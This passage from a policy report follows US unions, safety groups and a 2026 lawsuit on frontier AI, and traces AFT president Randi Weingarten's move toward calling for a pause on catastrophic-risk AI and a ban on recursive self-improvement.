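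Steinhauser's response matters for the alliance. In 2025 Senator Blackburn briefly accepted a ban on state AI laws that spared the ones she cared about. A year later two safety groups turned down a draft that replaced state laws on powerful models with federal rules. They had their own reasons, as Carson wanted states to be able to respond to new harms, but their refusal also helped artists and unions.

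| Organisation | Halt to data center construction | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Building-trades unions | Opposed | No position found |
| AFL-CIO | Asked for union-built data centers instead | Opposed |
| AFT | Did not support | Opposed |
| Flight attendants | Supported | Opposed |
| National Nurses United | Supported | No position found |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | No position found | Opposed the preemption |
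| Alliance for Secure AI | No position found | Praised the focus on catastrophic risk, opposed the preemption |

There is no known joint letter against the draft by unions and catastrophic-risk groups, though some of them had worked together on the workers' letter that spring. Massachusetts would have been an obvious place to cooperate, since Lynch's federation had members there who vote and Carson's group was already paying for advertisements, but there is no sign that they did. It is unclear whether any civil-rights organisation took a public position on the draft.

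The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act came before Congress in November. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), published ten days after the local votes, called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. It objected that the bill would take away the few powers that local, state and Tribal authorities have over large technology companies, and would speed up data center construction in return for token protection against higher electricity bills. On 30 November opponents protested at the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader.

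This bill could divide labor in a way the Great American AI Act did not. Construction unions have reason to support it because it promises more building, while nurses and flight attendants who backed Sanders's moratorium have reason to oppose it. It is unclear where the AFL-CIO, the main civil-rights groups and the catastrophic-risk organizations stand.

### A lawsuit that quotes the chief executives

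On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

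In 2023 Merchant and other critics called such warnings advertising. Now a consumer group is using them as evidence, and a chief executive who has said that AI might end humanity will find it awkward to deny the danger before a judge. The companies can still reply that warning about a risk does not amount to admitting an unfair practice, and that limits on research are a matter for Congress.

California's unfair competition law is more useful to plaintiffs who want a halt than to those who want money, because a judge can order a company to stop a practice but cannot award damages. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property themselves. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice. Stopping an entire line of research would still be an extraordinary order under a consumer law.

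The suit goes much further than the copyright cases Remmelt Ellen wanted to fund in 2023, because the order it seeks would stop all of the companies' frontier work. No union is known to support the suit.

### Weingarten and the AFT

The AFT has 1.8 million members, mostly in schools, hospitals and public services. It has worked closely with AI companies. The Real News Network reported that in 2025 the union announced a National Academy for AI Instruction in New York to train teachers, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

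In MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025), two New York chapter leaders complained that the union had launched the academy with little input from people like them, though they did not reject it outright.

Weingarten then became more critical of AI in classrooms. According to Sparks (2026), she called in May for broad restrictions on students' use of AI and described classroom technology as a "huge experiment on kids". Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that she had also appeared with Sanders at a press conference in April, while he was campaigning for the data center moratorium. But she later said that her union did not support a national moratorium.

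On 8 September the AFT, its New York City affiliate and Microsoft announced a privacy and safety standard for AI in schools. AFT (2026) describes the protections as legally enforceable, which makes them much firmer than the AFL-CIO's 2023 partnership with Microsoft appeared to be. A week later Weingarten sat on a panel at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Sanders and Steve Bannon both called for stronger oversight of AI. The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

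In AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), published on 20 September, Weingarten urged officials to make safety as important as innovation. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes her as writing that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". As far as the published parts of her statement show, she was not yet asking for a pause herself.

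On 1 December Weingarten went further in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026), calling for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier AI systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks". The pause would last until enforceable, independently verified safeguards were in place. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities without meaningful human oversight. No earlier call of this kind by the head of a large American union has been found.

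Weingarten's pause has no end date, unlike the one in the 2023 letter, and someone would first have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to be covered. That makes it more like the ban in the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Her demand on self-improvement is easier to apply, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* had already made a similar demand.

The companies' money does not seem to have kept her from calling for a pause that would apply to all three of the academy's funders. But she wrote that she was not asking anyone to walk away from companies that accept binding safeguards, so the academy can continue. The call for a pause also has little effect on those companies unless the union lobbies for it.

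The pause she supports is consistent with her position on data centers. She can ask OpenAI to stop training a dangerous model without asking electricians to stop work, since data centers also run the models people already use. But a long pause would weaken the companies' reason to build, so the construction unions could well oppose it.

Pensions are a harder problem. On 15 September the AFT had asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for an immediate investigation into the AI industry's debts, because a crash could damage its members' retirement savings. Stopping the industry's most ambitious projects might help cause such a crash. Weingarten could reasonably answer that a longer boom would lead to larger losses, but she did not address the conflict.

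She made the call in her own name. No record has turned up of the AFT's delegates or executive council voting on a pause, or of the AFL-CIO making a similar call.
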